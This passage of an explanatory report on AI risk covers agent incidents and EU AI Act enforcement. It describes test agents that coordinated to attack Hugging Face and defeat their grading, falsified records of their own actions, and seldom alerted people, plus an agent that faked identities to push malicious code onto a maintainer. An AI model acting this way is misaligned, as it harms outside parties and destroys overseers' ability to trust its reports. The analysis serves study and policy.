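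Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's data for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI repeated this initial explanation in August.

Wijk and colleagues think most agents had a different aim. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The main motive was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since another agent's record could reveal both an answer and how the scorer had judged it. Neither account suggests that the agents set out to harm Hugging Face.

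OpenAI's version of the test did not include the scorer the agents worried about. It never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had produced on the first evening. To foresee the attack, OpenAI would have had to predict both that its agents would cheat and that they would misunderstand how it was grading them.

Many agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. One refused to take part in what it called malicious activity. Another stopped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this deceptive. But these concerns rarely changed what agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them tried.

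The two reports are hardest to reconcile on whether agents hid what they did. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, all in small experiments. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The reports may be describing different logs, but anyone who relies on transcripts to supervise agents needs to know which statement is right.

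The investigation's independence was also limited. OpenAI set the dates, and it and the investigators agreed on seven questions to investigate, six of which closely match ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, although the investigators say they could indicate where it had removed anything important. The investigators could not run the main model. Because the transcripts were so long, they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents, and could not rule out that it misled them.

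Their remit did not cover how training produced the behaviour, so the only account of this is OpenAI's own. METR has called for independent researchers to investigate such causes, and The Decoder reports that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

### Ten runs out of 122

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that seven models attempted 122 times in total. In 10 of these attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

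In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

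No agent escaped from its test environment, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

The risk looks very different depending on which runs or agents one counts:

| Group | Number that acted | Share |
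|---|---|---|
| AISI, all runs | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| AISI, five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| OpenAI, all agents launched | About 700 of tens of thousands | Under 4% |
| OpenAI, agents on the message board | About 700 of about 1,200 | About 58% |

The 8% figure pools all the models, so it doesn't give the rate for any one of them. It depends on how often AISI happened to run each model, and would have been higher if Mythos 5 had made up half of the runs. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would give 16%, but this counts some runs several times, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

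If the nine Mythos 5 runs were independent, the true rate for that model in this exercise could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs were not fully independent. Although the test consisted of 122 separate runs, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused that agent's accounts and materials.

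For OpenAI's agents, "under 4%" and "58%" are both correct. The first figure is evidence that most agents kept to their task or at least never found the board. The second is the rate of the behaviour among agents that did find it. Both come from hacking tests with the filters off, so neither measures the chance that an agent in ordinary use would attack someone.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

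Lewis Hammond and colleagues had set out a way to classify such failures more than a year earlier, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They distinguish three kinds by asking what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate:

- Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to work together. Two delivery robots that both want to avoid a collision may step to the same side.
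- Conflict occurs when agents have different goals and this keeps them from cooperating. Two companies' purchasing agents might keep outbidding each other for a scarce part until both have overpaid.
- Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people do not want them to, like the simulated traders that learned to share high profits.

The Hugging Face attack fits collusion best. OpenAI needed the agents to work separately so that it could measure each one's ability, and they worked together to defeat the measurement. The case is unusual because some of the agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the rest, whereas colluding firms expect to profit. Unlike the simulated traders, which exchanged no messages, OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands in plain view, but too few people understood what they were seeing.

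The agents also coordinated poorly at times. They overwrote one another's files, and one accidentally impersonated another. They developed a system of vetoes to prevent such accidents, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. These failures probably helped Hugging Face, since better-organised agents could have done more damage. Eliminating miscoordination between agents in general would also make unwanted cooperation more effective.

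The category of conflict hardly fits. It concerns agents that fail to cooperate with one another, so the attack on Hugging Face does not itself count. The agents had separate tasks and could have competed for help, but Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that agents tried to benefit from others' work without contributing.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make such failures more likely. One is emergent agency, where a group of agents can develop goals or abilities that its members lack. The experiments in which agents sacrificed their own runs are a fairly good example. The framework was useful for naming what might go wrong, but OpenAI could not use it to calculate whether 30 agents or 3,000 would join an attack.

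### Was it only a badly designed test?

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required several unlikely things at once: impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It never intended to release the main model. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the tendency to attack outside systems fell more than 100-fold in some experiments. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products.

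The suspicion of a stunt is hard to reconcile with AISI's findings, because AISI is a government body that sells no models and it found the same kind of behaviour in its own tests. Anthropic had also disclosed in late July that its models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Within about a month, three institutions had reported agents acting against outsiders.

These cases are less independent than they appear, because all three institutions were testing hacking skills. AISI says that open internet access and disabled filters were common practice in such tests, and that there is no clear sign of similar activity elsewhere. Three organisations that make the same risky choice can get the same bad result, and that result need not be evidence of how agents behave in ordinary tasks such as booking flights.

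But the "bad test" explanation does not cover everything. OpenAI's agents left their first notes in May while working on ordinary tasks, including a search for a missing file of protein data. In some of AISI's runs, agents targeted real people even though they had the information they needed to solve the challenge as intended. The public can use GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in both incidents, but only with its filters on.

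The hundredfold reduction is encouraging but preliminary, and OpenAI measured it on its own models. The number of remaining cases also depends on how many agents are in use. If an agent misbehaves in one test run in 100, and safeguards reduce this to one in 10,000, a service with a million comparable runs a day would still have 100 cases a day. Most ordinary tasks give an agent far less reason to attack anything, so the true number could be close to zero, but no one has published the data needed to estimate it.

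It made little difference to Hugging Face whether the agents came from a test or a product. The company had not agreed to take part, and none of OpenAI's product safeguards protected it. The risk from agents therefore depends on how developers use them internally as well as on what they sell, and outsiders can see very little of that internal use.

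## Regulation: the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

Outsiders know about the July attack mainly from what OpenAI disclosed or let investigators see. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, now lets a public authority question developers about such incidents and fine them. The Act has one set of rules for particular uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, and another for general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office.

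### Which models carry systemic risk

Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, tell the businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the EU defines as a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.

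A model belongs in the stricter class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. There is no agreed way to measure this, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) arithmetic operations.

Engineers estimate this number with a rule of thumb: six operations for each weight in the model and each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

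6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is almost four times the threshold. A version with 70 billion weights, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may then argue that the model does not carry systemic risk. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the stricter class, for example because of its test results or its number of users.

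The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

### The Code of Practice and the missing risk to jobs

The Act does not specify how to do all this, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the law. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

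Its chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that companies must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or of people who make important decisions

For each risk, the company defines levels of danger. One level might be that a model could guide a novice through making a known virus. The company then tests the model, adds safeguards, and decides whether the remaining risk is within limits it chose itself in advance. It sends the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model, and the office can object.

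Employment is not among the four systemic risks. Job losses fit the Act's definition of systemic risk poorly. Another reason is probably that a developer can test before release whether its model gives useful advice about viruses, but cannot test how many firms will stop hiring trainees. The Code does require companies to look for further systemic risks, and its examples include risks to economic security. A company could therefore choose to study job losses, but it would be hard to penalise one that didn't.

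The Act does deal with work elsewhere. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and the management of workers, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Those rules concern how an employer uses AI to choose or supervise people. A firm could break them by using AI to reject applicants unfairly, but not by replacing all its trainees with AI.

The Code's four risks are also narrower than the Act's examples. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) selected four categories from the Act for a survey, including disruption of critical sectors and harmful discrimination, neither of which the Code lists separately.

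### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to examine models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

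The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in the EU, so his date is probably more reliable than the 29 August given in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. EU officials cite the number of requests as a sign that the law works, but most of the requests seem to concern copyright and transparency rather than safety.

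In October the Commission turned to the summer's incidents. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described this as the Act's first enforcement test. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on the Euronews report, the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

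On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more questions, asking how many incidents had happened, which models were involved and whether any had affected Europe. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The report relies on unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

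#### Does the Act cover tests?

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected during testing. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, a Commission spokesman replies that the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Bloomberg's sources argue more narrowly that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

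Of the attacking models, the Commission's case looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the main one. The public could already use Sol, so if OpenAI offered it in the EU, the duties to assess and secure it applied in July. OpenAI never planned to release the main model. If duties begin only when a model reaches the market, a company could run its most dangerous model internally for years without having to meet them.

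#### The delayed rules

In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

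The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services.

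### Four difficulties for regulators

Bengio and colleagues describe four kinds of difficulty in managing the risks of general-purpose AI, and the AI Act has faced all of them. They are gaps in scientific understanding, information that companies hold, market failures, and institutions that are slow or poorly coordinated.

#### Scientific understanding

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations exists because nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model is. Training computation is a rough substitute that a developer can estimate before training begins, but it leaves out the computation that a model uses later to answer questions.

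That omission has become more important. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have achieved particularly large gains in mathematics, software and science by letting models work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Each token that a model produces takes about two operations per weight. For the model with 70 billion weights, the figures are:

| Use | Tokens produced | Operations in use | Operations in training |
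|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 500 | 7 × 10¹³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Long reasoning | 50,000 | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 attempts with long reasoning | 5,000,000 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

The last row uses 10,000 times as much computation as the first, but the training total stays the same, below the threshold. The extra attempts can make a large difference. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of breaking into a particular system on each attempt. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker can easily see which attempt worked.

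This weakness matters more for smaller models that anyone can download and run for as long as they like than for the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are very probably above the threshold anyway. The Commission could put a smaller model in the stricter class, but it would first have to notice that the model was dangerous. The threshold can also cover too many models, because as chips become cheaper, more developers will exceed 10²⁵ operations with models that are far from the most advanced.

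#### Information held by companies

Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in November that companies had reported incidents to the AI Office as the Act requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

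A duty to report cannot solve that last problem. Under the Code, a company must report a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack about nine days after the break-in, so the five days would have begun only then. Poor monitoring therefore gives a company more time to report, unless the regulator also checks the monitoring.

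There are few outside checks. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, point out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about training computation and test results. This is sensible, since a developer that understated its training computation could avoid those duties.

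#### Market failures

Developers pay for safety tests, but other people may suffer most of the harm if the tests are poor. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's decision to switch off its filters. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. Competition makes this problem harder to avoid, and EU officials have warned that fierce competition is pushing powerful models onto the market without enough testing.

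Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer €50 million in lost sales and reduce the chance of an accident from 12% to 2%. If the accident would cost outsiders €1 billion, the testing reduces the expected harm by €100 million, so it is worth doing for society. But a developer that pays for none of the harm saves €50 million by skipping it.

A fine can change the decision, but a large maximum fine has little effect if the regulator rarely finds violations. The maximum for this company is 3% of its revenue, or €600 million. If skipping the test carries a 10% chance of that fine, the expected cost is €60 million and the company should do the test. If the chance is 5%, the expected cost is €30 million and the company still gains by skipping the test.

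#### Slow and uncoordinated institutions

The chance of finding a violation depends partly on how many staff the AI Office has. It employs about 125 people. Its evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Benifei, who supports the Act, considers this far too few.

In the Omnibus, the EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has now published the reference to the first such standard, on quality management. The rules for recruitment were due to start in August 2026, before that standard was available, and are now due 16 months later. If the length of software tasks that agents can complete continues to double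 every 4.6 months, it will grow about elevenfold in those 16 months.

Coordination between countries is also poor. The EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export controls. According to Business Standard, the UN panel found that some national AI laws contradict one another and that there are no shared standards for evaluating AI systems. The article also cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, that take no part in the main international discussions on AI.

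### The evidence dilemma

All these difficulties make it harder to choose when to regulate, a choice Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may write an ineffective rule into law, while one that waits for strong evidence may act only after serious harm. The training threshold could prove to be an ineffective early rule. But the EU's powers to enforce the Act did not take effect until three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. There are three common answers to the dilemma.

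#### Duties before release

The AI Act is mostly precautionary, requiring developers to examine a model before selling it. The case for this is strongest when harm is irreversible. For example, a developer cannot recall copies of a downloadable model that turns out to help people make biological weapons. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues surveyed 76 experts on 27 safety measures. Depending on the risk, 70–86% agreed that risk assessments before release would help, and 62–87% agreed that independent audits before release would. These are opinions about measures that few companies had fully tried, and only about 8% of the experts worked in industry. Uuk and colleagues also assumed that competent regulators would oversee the measures, which is optimistic for an evaluation unit of 36 people.

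The main drawback is that harmless products also face delay and expense. A €2 million assessment is trivial for a company with revenue of €20 billion but could ruin one with €5 million. Few small firms can afford to train a model above the threshold, so this objection applies less to the stricter duties for models than to the high-risk rules, which also cover small makers of recruitment software.

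#### Restraint until harm is clear

President Trump firmly opposes regulating the AI industry and has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax". According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Virkkunen acknowledges that the US administration objects to international rules because it thinks they would hold back innovation.

Early fears about AI have sometimes been wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote short passages of text, because it feared misuse. OpenAI released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A law written that spring might have restricted a fairly harmless technology and done nothing about AI agents, which hardly existed. Courts and existing laws on fraud and hacking can also deal with many harms without an AI law.

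If the government waits, people have to suffer harm before it acts. Even then, people may disagree about whether the danger is real. The July attack persuaded many people that it was, while OpenAI called the attack an outlier. Restraint is reasonable for AI that writes bad advertisements, because a government can correct a mistake later, but it is much harder to defend for weapons that could kill thousands of people the first time someone uses them. The American approach is also less hands-off than it sounds, as the export controls on Mythos show.

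#### Resilience

A government can also prepare for harm without predicting which model will cause it. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* describes a guide, published with Mila's support, that recommends this kind of resilience. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole societies, looking beyond safeguards on the technology to assess how vulnerable a society is and how well it could cope. This approach becomes more useful as dangerous capabilities spread to many models, because a regulator can't supervise every copy.

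Suppose a country has 500 hospitals and a secure backup costs each of them €200,000. For €100 million, all of them could restore their records after an attack, whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or no AI at all. The country would not need any AI company's cooperation, and the same backups would help after a fire.

Hospitals pay for resilience, even though the developer may have created the danger and earns money from the model. Backups can restore lost records, but not the health of people infected by a new virus. Resilience seems the best first investment against cyberattacks because it works even if the forecasts are wrong. The case for requiring tests before a model's release is stronger for biological weapons.

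### Rules in the United States and China

In September 2026, President Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures resemble parts of the European Code, but the accord is voluntary and no authority can fine a company that breaks its promises. Companies can put such an agreement into practice or abandon it within weeks.

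Some American states have binding laws. California's, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report critical incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law therefore explicitly covers internal use, while in Europe it is disputed whether the rules do. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

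China requires companies to have many public AI services assessed and registered before launch, and its rules control political content as well as safety. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, which the authorities updated in September 2025, covers social effects beyond the four risks in the European Code, such as changes to employment. However, the Framework is guidance rather than law, so it does not oblige anyone to reduce the risks it names.

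### Who pays when something goes wrong?

Liability law determines who must compensate a victim. It could also reduce the market failure, because a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them even without a regulator's oversight. But the EU shelved a planned law that would have made it easier to hold AI companies liable.

The difficulty is that several parties usually contribute to the harm. Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot to advise patients on whether they need an urgent appointment. One company developed the model, another built the chatbot, and the clinic chose to let it answer without a nurse's review. A patient with chest pain doesn't mention that the pain spreads to his arm. The chatbot tells him to stay at home, and he has a heart attack.

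The developer can point to its terms of use, which forbid medical decisions without supervision. The chatbot company can blame the model or the clinic, and the clinic can say it relied on both suppliers. All of them can point out that the patient left out a symptom. The patient may be unable to show what went wrong, because the model can answer the same question differently the next time and the developer may have updated it since.

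Even good statistics may not be enough to determine each party's share. Suppose the chatbot gives 20 dangerous answers in every 1,000. Better instructions from the chatbot company would halve that number, and so would a nurse's review. Either change alone would prevent 10, but both together would prevent only 15, because the nurse would have caught five of the same answers. A court that held each party liable for every answer it could have prevented would count those five twice. The court also could not tell from the figures which change would have saved this patient.

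Agents add another problem, because they can take steps that no one requested. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that it is unclear who is responsible if a developer sells a model that then hacks a website. For the incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, one could reasonably blame either Anthropic, which had trained the model that caused most of the trouble, or the institute, which had switched off the model's filters and given it internet access.

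Making the developer pay in every case would be simple, and developers know the most about their models. But they would then also pay for harm caused by a clinic's decision to save money on nurses, and might stop offering models for medicine. Making the clinic pay would encourage careful use, but the clinic could not correct a fault in the model's weights. A workable rule probably has to let the patient claim from any of the companies involved and let those companies divide the cost through their contracts.

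The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes some way towards this. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective AI system can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, and a court may presume a defect if the technology makes one too difficult to prove. But the directive protects only individuals. A European company attacked by someone else's agents, as Hugging Face was, would still have to rely on national law and prove who was at fault.

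## Why reliance on AI makes complex systems harder to predict and control

Official reports warn that whole systems, such as hospital networks, markets and power grids, will become harder to predict and control as they come to rely on AI. Regulators and courts, by contrast, mostly deal with one product or one accident at a time. Six mechanisms could make these systems harder to predict and control: unforeseen interactions, shared causes of failure, chain reactions, feedback, misleading tests and speed. Several of these are among the 50 sources of systemic risk that Uuk and colleagues found in the academic literature.

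Being able to predict an event doesn't mean being able to control it. Astronomers can predict an eclipse, for example, but can't prevent it. Some control is also possible without detailed prediction. An electrician can't predict which appliance in a house will short-circuit, but a fuse limits the damage from any of them. Similarly, people can live with AI systems that they can't predict in detail, as long as safeguards keep the failures small.

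### Unforeseen interactions

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of accidents in complex systems after a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. A valve that should have closed stayed open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room went out, but this meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. From other instruments, the operators concluded that the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency supply.

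In *Normal Accidents*, published in 1984 and updated in 1999, Perrow argued that a system with two features will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. The first is interactive complexity, where the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators do not understand. The second is tight coupling, which leaves no time to work out what is happening. A university has only the first feature, because its staff have time to deal with most mistakes.

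The number of possible interactions in a system grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and 20 can form 190. General-purpose AI also creates unplanned links, because almost any text that a model reads can affect what it does. If an agent reads customers' emails and can issue refunds, a sentence in an email can trigger a payment. OpenAI's agents turned a store for software packages into a message board, which the company's engineers had not intended.

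Perrow also warned that extra safeguards add complexity and can cause new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl in 1986, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Similarly, a company that uses a second AI model to monitor the first adds another part that can fail or raise false alarms. The monitor may well be worth having, but the company should test the two models together as well as separately.

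### Shared causes of failure

Duplicating a part protects a system only if the two copies fail for different reasons. The booster rockets of the space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals in each joint. On a cold morning in January 1986, the first seal failed, which led the second to fail. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues add in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that the second seal had made managers too confident about launching in the cold.

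Now imagine that a hospital uses two AI systems to check prescriptions, and that each misses 1% of the dangerous ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same prescription with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000. But perhaps a tenth of each system's mistakes have a cause that always affects both, such as an error in a textbook from which both learned. With *p* for the 1% and β (beta) for the shared tenth, the chance that both fail is

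β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)² = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00108

That is about eleven times as often as with unrelated mistakes.

| Share of mistakes with a common cause | Both systems miss a dangerous prescription |
|---|---|
| 0% | Once in 10,000 |
| 1% | Once in 5,050 |
| 10% | Once in 925 |
| 50% | Once in 199 |
| 100% | Once in 100 |

If even 1% of each system's misses have a common cause, almost twice as many dangerous prescriptions get through as when the systems fail independently. Adding a third system hardly helps if the common cause affects that one too. If the share is 10%, all three would still miss about one dangerous prescription in 1,000.

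#### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Nobody knows β for language models in hospitals, but researchers have measured how similar language models' errors are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both answered wrongly. In one set of results, from 71 models, the pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. In another, from 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

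Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did the more accurate models, even when from different companies. A hospital that buys from the two best suppliers may therefore get less protection than it expects. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests this happens because models from different companies often have the same basic design, similar training methods and much of the same training text.

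The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both have failed, so it is not an estimate of β, which depends on how often they fail together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test closer to the practical question. Fifteen models voted on legal questions, and the majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. If 15 models made unrelated mistakes and each was right 75% of the time, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

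Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions about future events, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that rise and fall together. If the models are equally accurate and unbiased on average, averaging their three forecasts reduces the mean squared error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were unrelated. The correlation probably exaggerates the models' similarity, though, because some events surprise every forecaster.

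Flawed tests can also make models look more alike than they are. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer to each of seven questions, but six of those questions had an incorrect official answer or more than one right answer. Comparing models with random choice can also overstate their similarity, because some wrong answers tempt people too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the amount of excess agreement researchers find depends on the baseline they use and on which models and questions they include. The exact amount of shared error is therefore uncertain, but a hospital would need strong evidence to assume that there is none.

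#### Many users of one model

The problem is more obvious when many organisations use the same model. Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models support applications in healthcare, finance and education.

If each of 100 hospitals has its own AI system with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, about one system fails each year, and neighbouring hospitals can take the patients. If all 100 hospitals use a single model with the same 1% chance of failing, the average is still one hospital a year, but when the model fails, it fails at all 100 at once, and no neighbouring hospital can take the patients.

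A failure of the shared model is also harder to foresee. Over 20 years, the separate systems would produce about 20 failures for hospitals to learn from. The shared model would have an 82% chance of producing none, but 20 years without a failure would be weak evidence that it was safe.

Shared models do not always cause this kind of harm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine the fear that if all employers use one algorithm, the people it rejects will never find work. They point out that an employer whose first choice has taken another job will hire the next person on the list. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people stay unemployed whether employers use one algorithm or many.

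This is a good argument about hiring, where a job that one applicant loses goes to another, but it doesn't apply to the hospitals, because nobody gains when 100 systems fail. Hedden and Raghavan also accept that several different algorithms can provide better information than a single one of similar quality. That concession is somewhat persuasive because Raghavan co-wrote an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of shared algorithms and now thinks critics have exaggerated the problem.

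### Chain reactions

One failure can cause others. If each failure triggers *R* others on average, and *R* is below 1, the expected total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*)

For example, a firm sends a wrong delivery date to three customers, and each customer that doesn't notice the mistake sends it to three more. If clerks check the dates and only one firm in six passes the mistake on, *R* is 3 × 1/6, or 0.5, and the mistake affects two firms on average, including the first. If AI agents replace the clerks and 30% of firms pass it on, *R* is 0.9 and the mistake affects ten firms on average. That is five times as many firms, even though the share that pass on the mistake has less than doubled.

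The damage also becomes harder to predict as *R* approaches 1. If an investigator knows only that *R* is between 0.85 and 0.95, the expected total could be anywhere from about 7 to 20 firms. Individual cases vary even more. With an *R* of 0.9 in this example, about a third of mistakes go no further than the first firm, while a few reach dozens. A company could easily see several harmless cases and conclude that the system is safe. If *R* reaches 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and a mistake can keep spreading until someone stops it or there are no firms left for it to reach.

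In real systems, *R* changes. On an overloaded power grid, each line that fails puts more load on the others, so *R* rises. In business, *R* may fall once firms hear about a mistake and start checking. There is little evidence yet on how far mistakes spread between different companies' AI systems. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents followed one agent's example, but those agents shared a message board and worked for a single developer.

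### Predictions that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a traffic forecast can affect what it predicts, so an accurate forecast can become wrong when people act on it. Suppose the main road into a city takes 30 minutes, while a side road takes 20 minutes when empty and one minute longer for every 50 cars. If a navigation app sends 1,000 drivers down the side road because it is empty, their journey takes 40 minutes instead of the predicted 20.

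Feedback can also spoil the data a model learns from. Doctors use antibiotics to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Imagine that 40 of every 100 patients with certain test results develop it. An AI tool warns the doctors, they treat these patients early, and only 10 become seriously ill. If the hospital then trains the next version of the tool on these new records, it will estimate the risk for patients with the same test results at 10%. It may stop warning doctors about them, and more patients will become ill again.

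Feedback can also correct errors. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a freight market in which AI agents make the shippers' choices, and prices, capacities and ratings respond to those choices. The agents' choices were extremely similar on the first day, but whether they stayed similar depended on the market's institutions rather than on which models the agents used. For instance, a carrier that raises its prices when too many customers arrive will send some of them elsewhere. Earlier studies of shared algorithms kept such conditions fixed, so they may have overestimated how long the similarity would last.

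### What tests miss

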